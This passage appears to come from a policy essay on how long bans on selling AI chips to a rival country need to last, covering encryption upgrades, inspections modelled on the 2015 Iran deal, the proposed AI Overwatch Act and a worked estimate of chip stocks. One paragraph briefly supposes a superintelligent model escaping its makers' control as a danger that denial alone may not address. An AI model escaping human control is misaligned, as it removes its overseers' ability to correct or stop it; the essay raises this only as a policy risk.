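A ban on a fixed capability can end once that capability is no longer dangerous in the target's hands. The day before Huang testified, the US National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organizations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI were putting current systems at risk. Denial succeeds if it keeps the target from the relevant models for the limited number of years most organizations need to finish upgrading, even if the target gets such a model the following year.

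Defenses like this exist for only some dangers. If the danger is that a superintelligent model would escape its makers' control, better security on other people's computers may not help. Denial would then have to last until researchers knew how to build such a model safely and the target could be trusted to use the method. Nobody can predict when that will be, so the treaty proposals rely on inspections as well as a ban. If inspectors could reliably see what models a country trained, that country could buy chips again, much as Iran could keep some centrifuges under the 2015 agreement.

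A ban meant to preserve a lead has no natural end. The leading country might use the extra time to make its own systems safe or to negotiate from strength, and then relax the ban. But if it wants the lead for its own sake, it would have reason to renew the ban every year, because the target would start to close the gap as soon as sales resumed.

Political commitments are much shorter than most of these periods. The AI Overwatch Act, which McGuire also expects to pass by the end of 2026, would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months. In the example with yearly halving and no lost chips, a target that starts with a tenth of the chips it needs would have more than a quarter of what it needs after 18 months. If the ban lapsed then, the target could reach the fixed level at once by buying about two and a half times its existing stock of chips.
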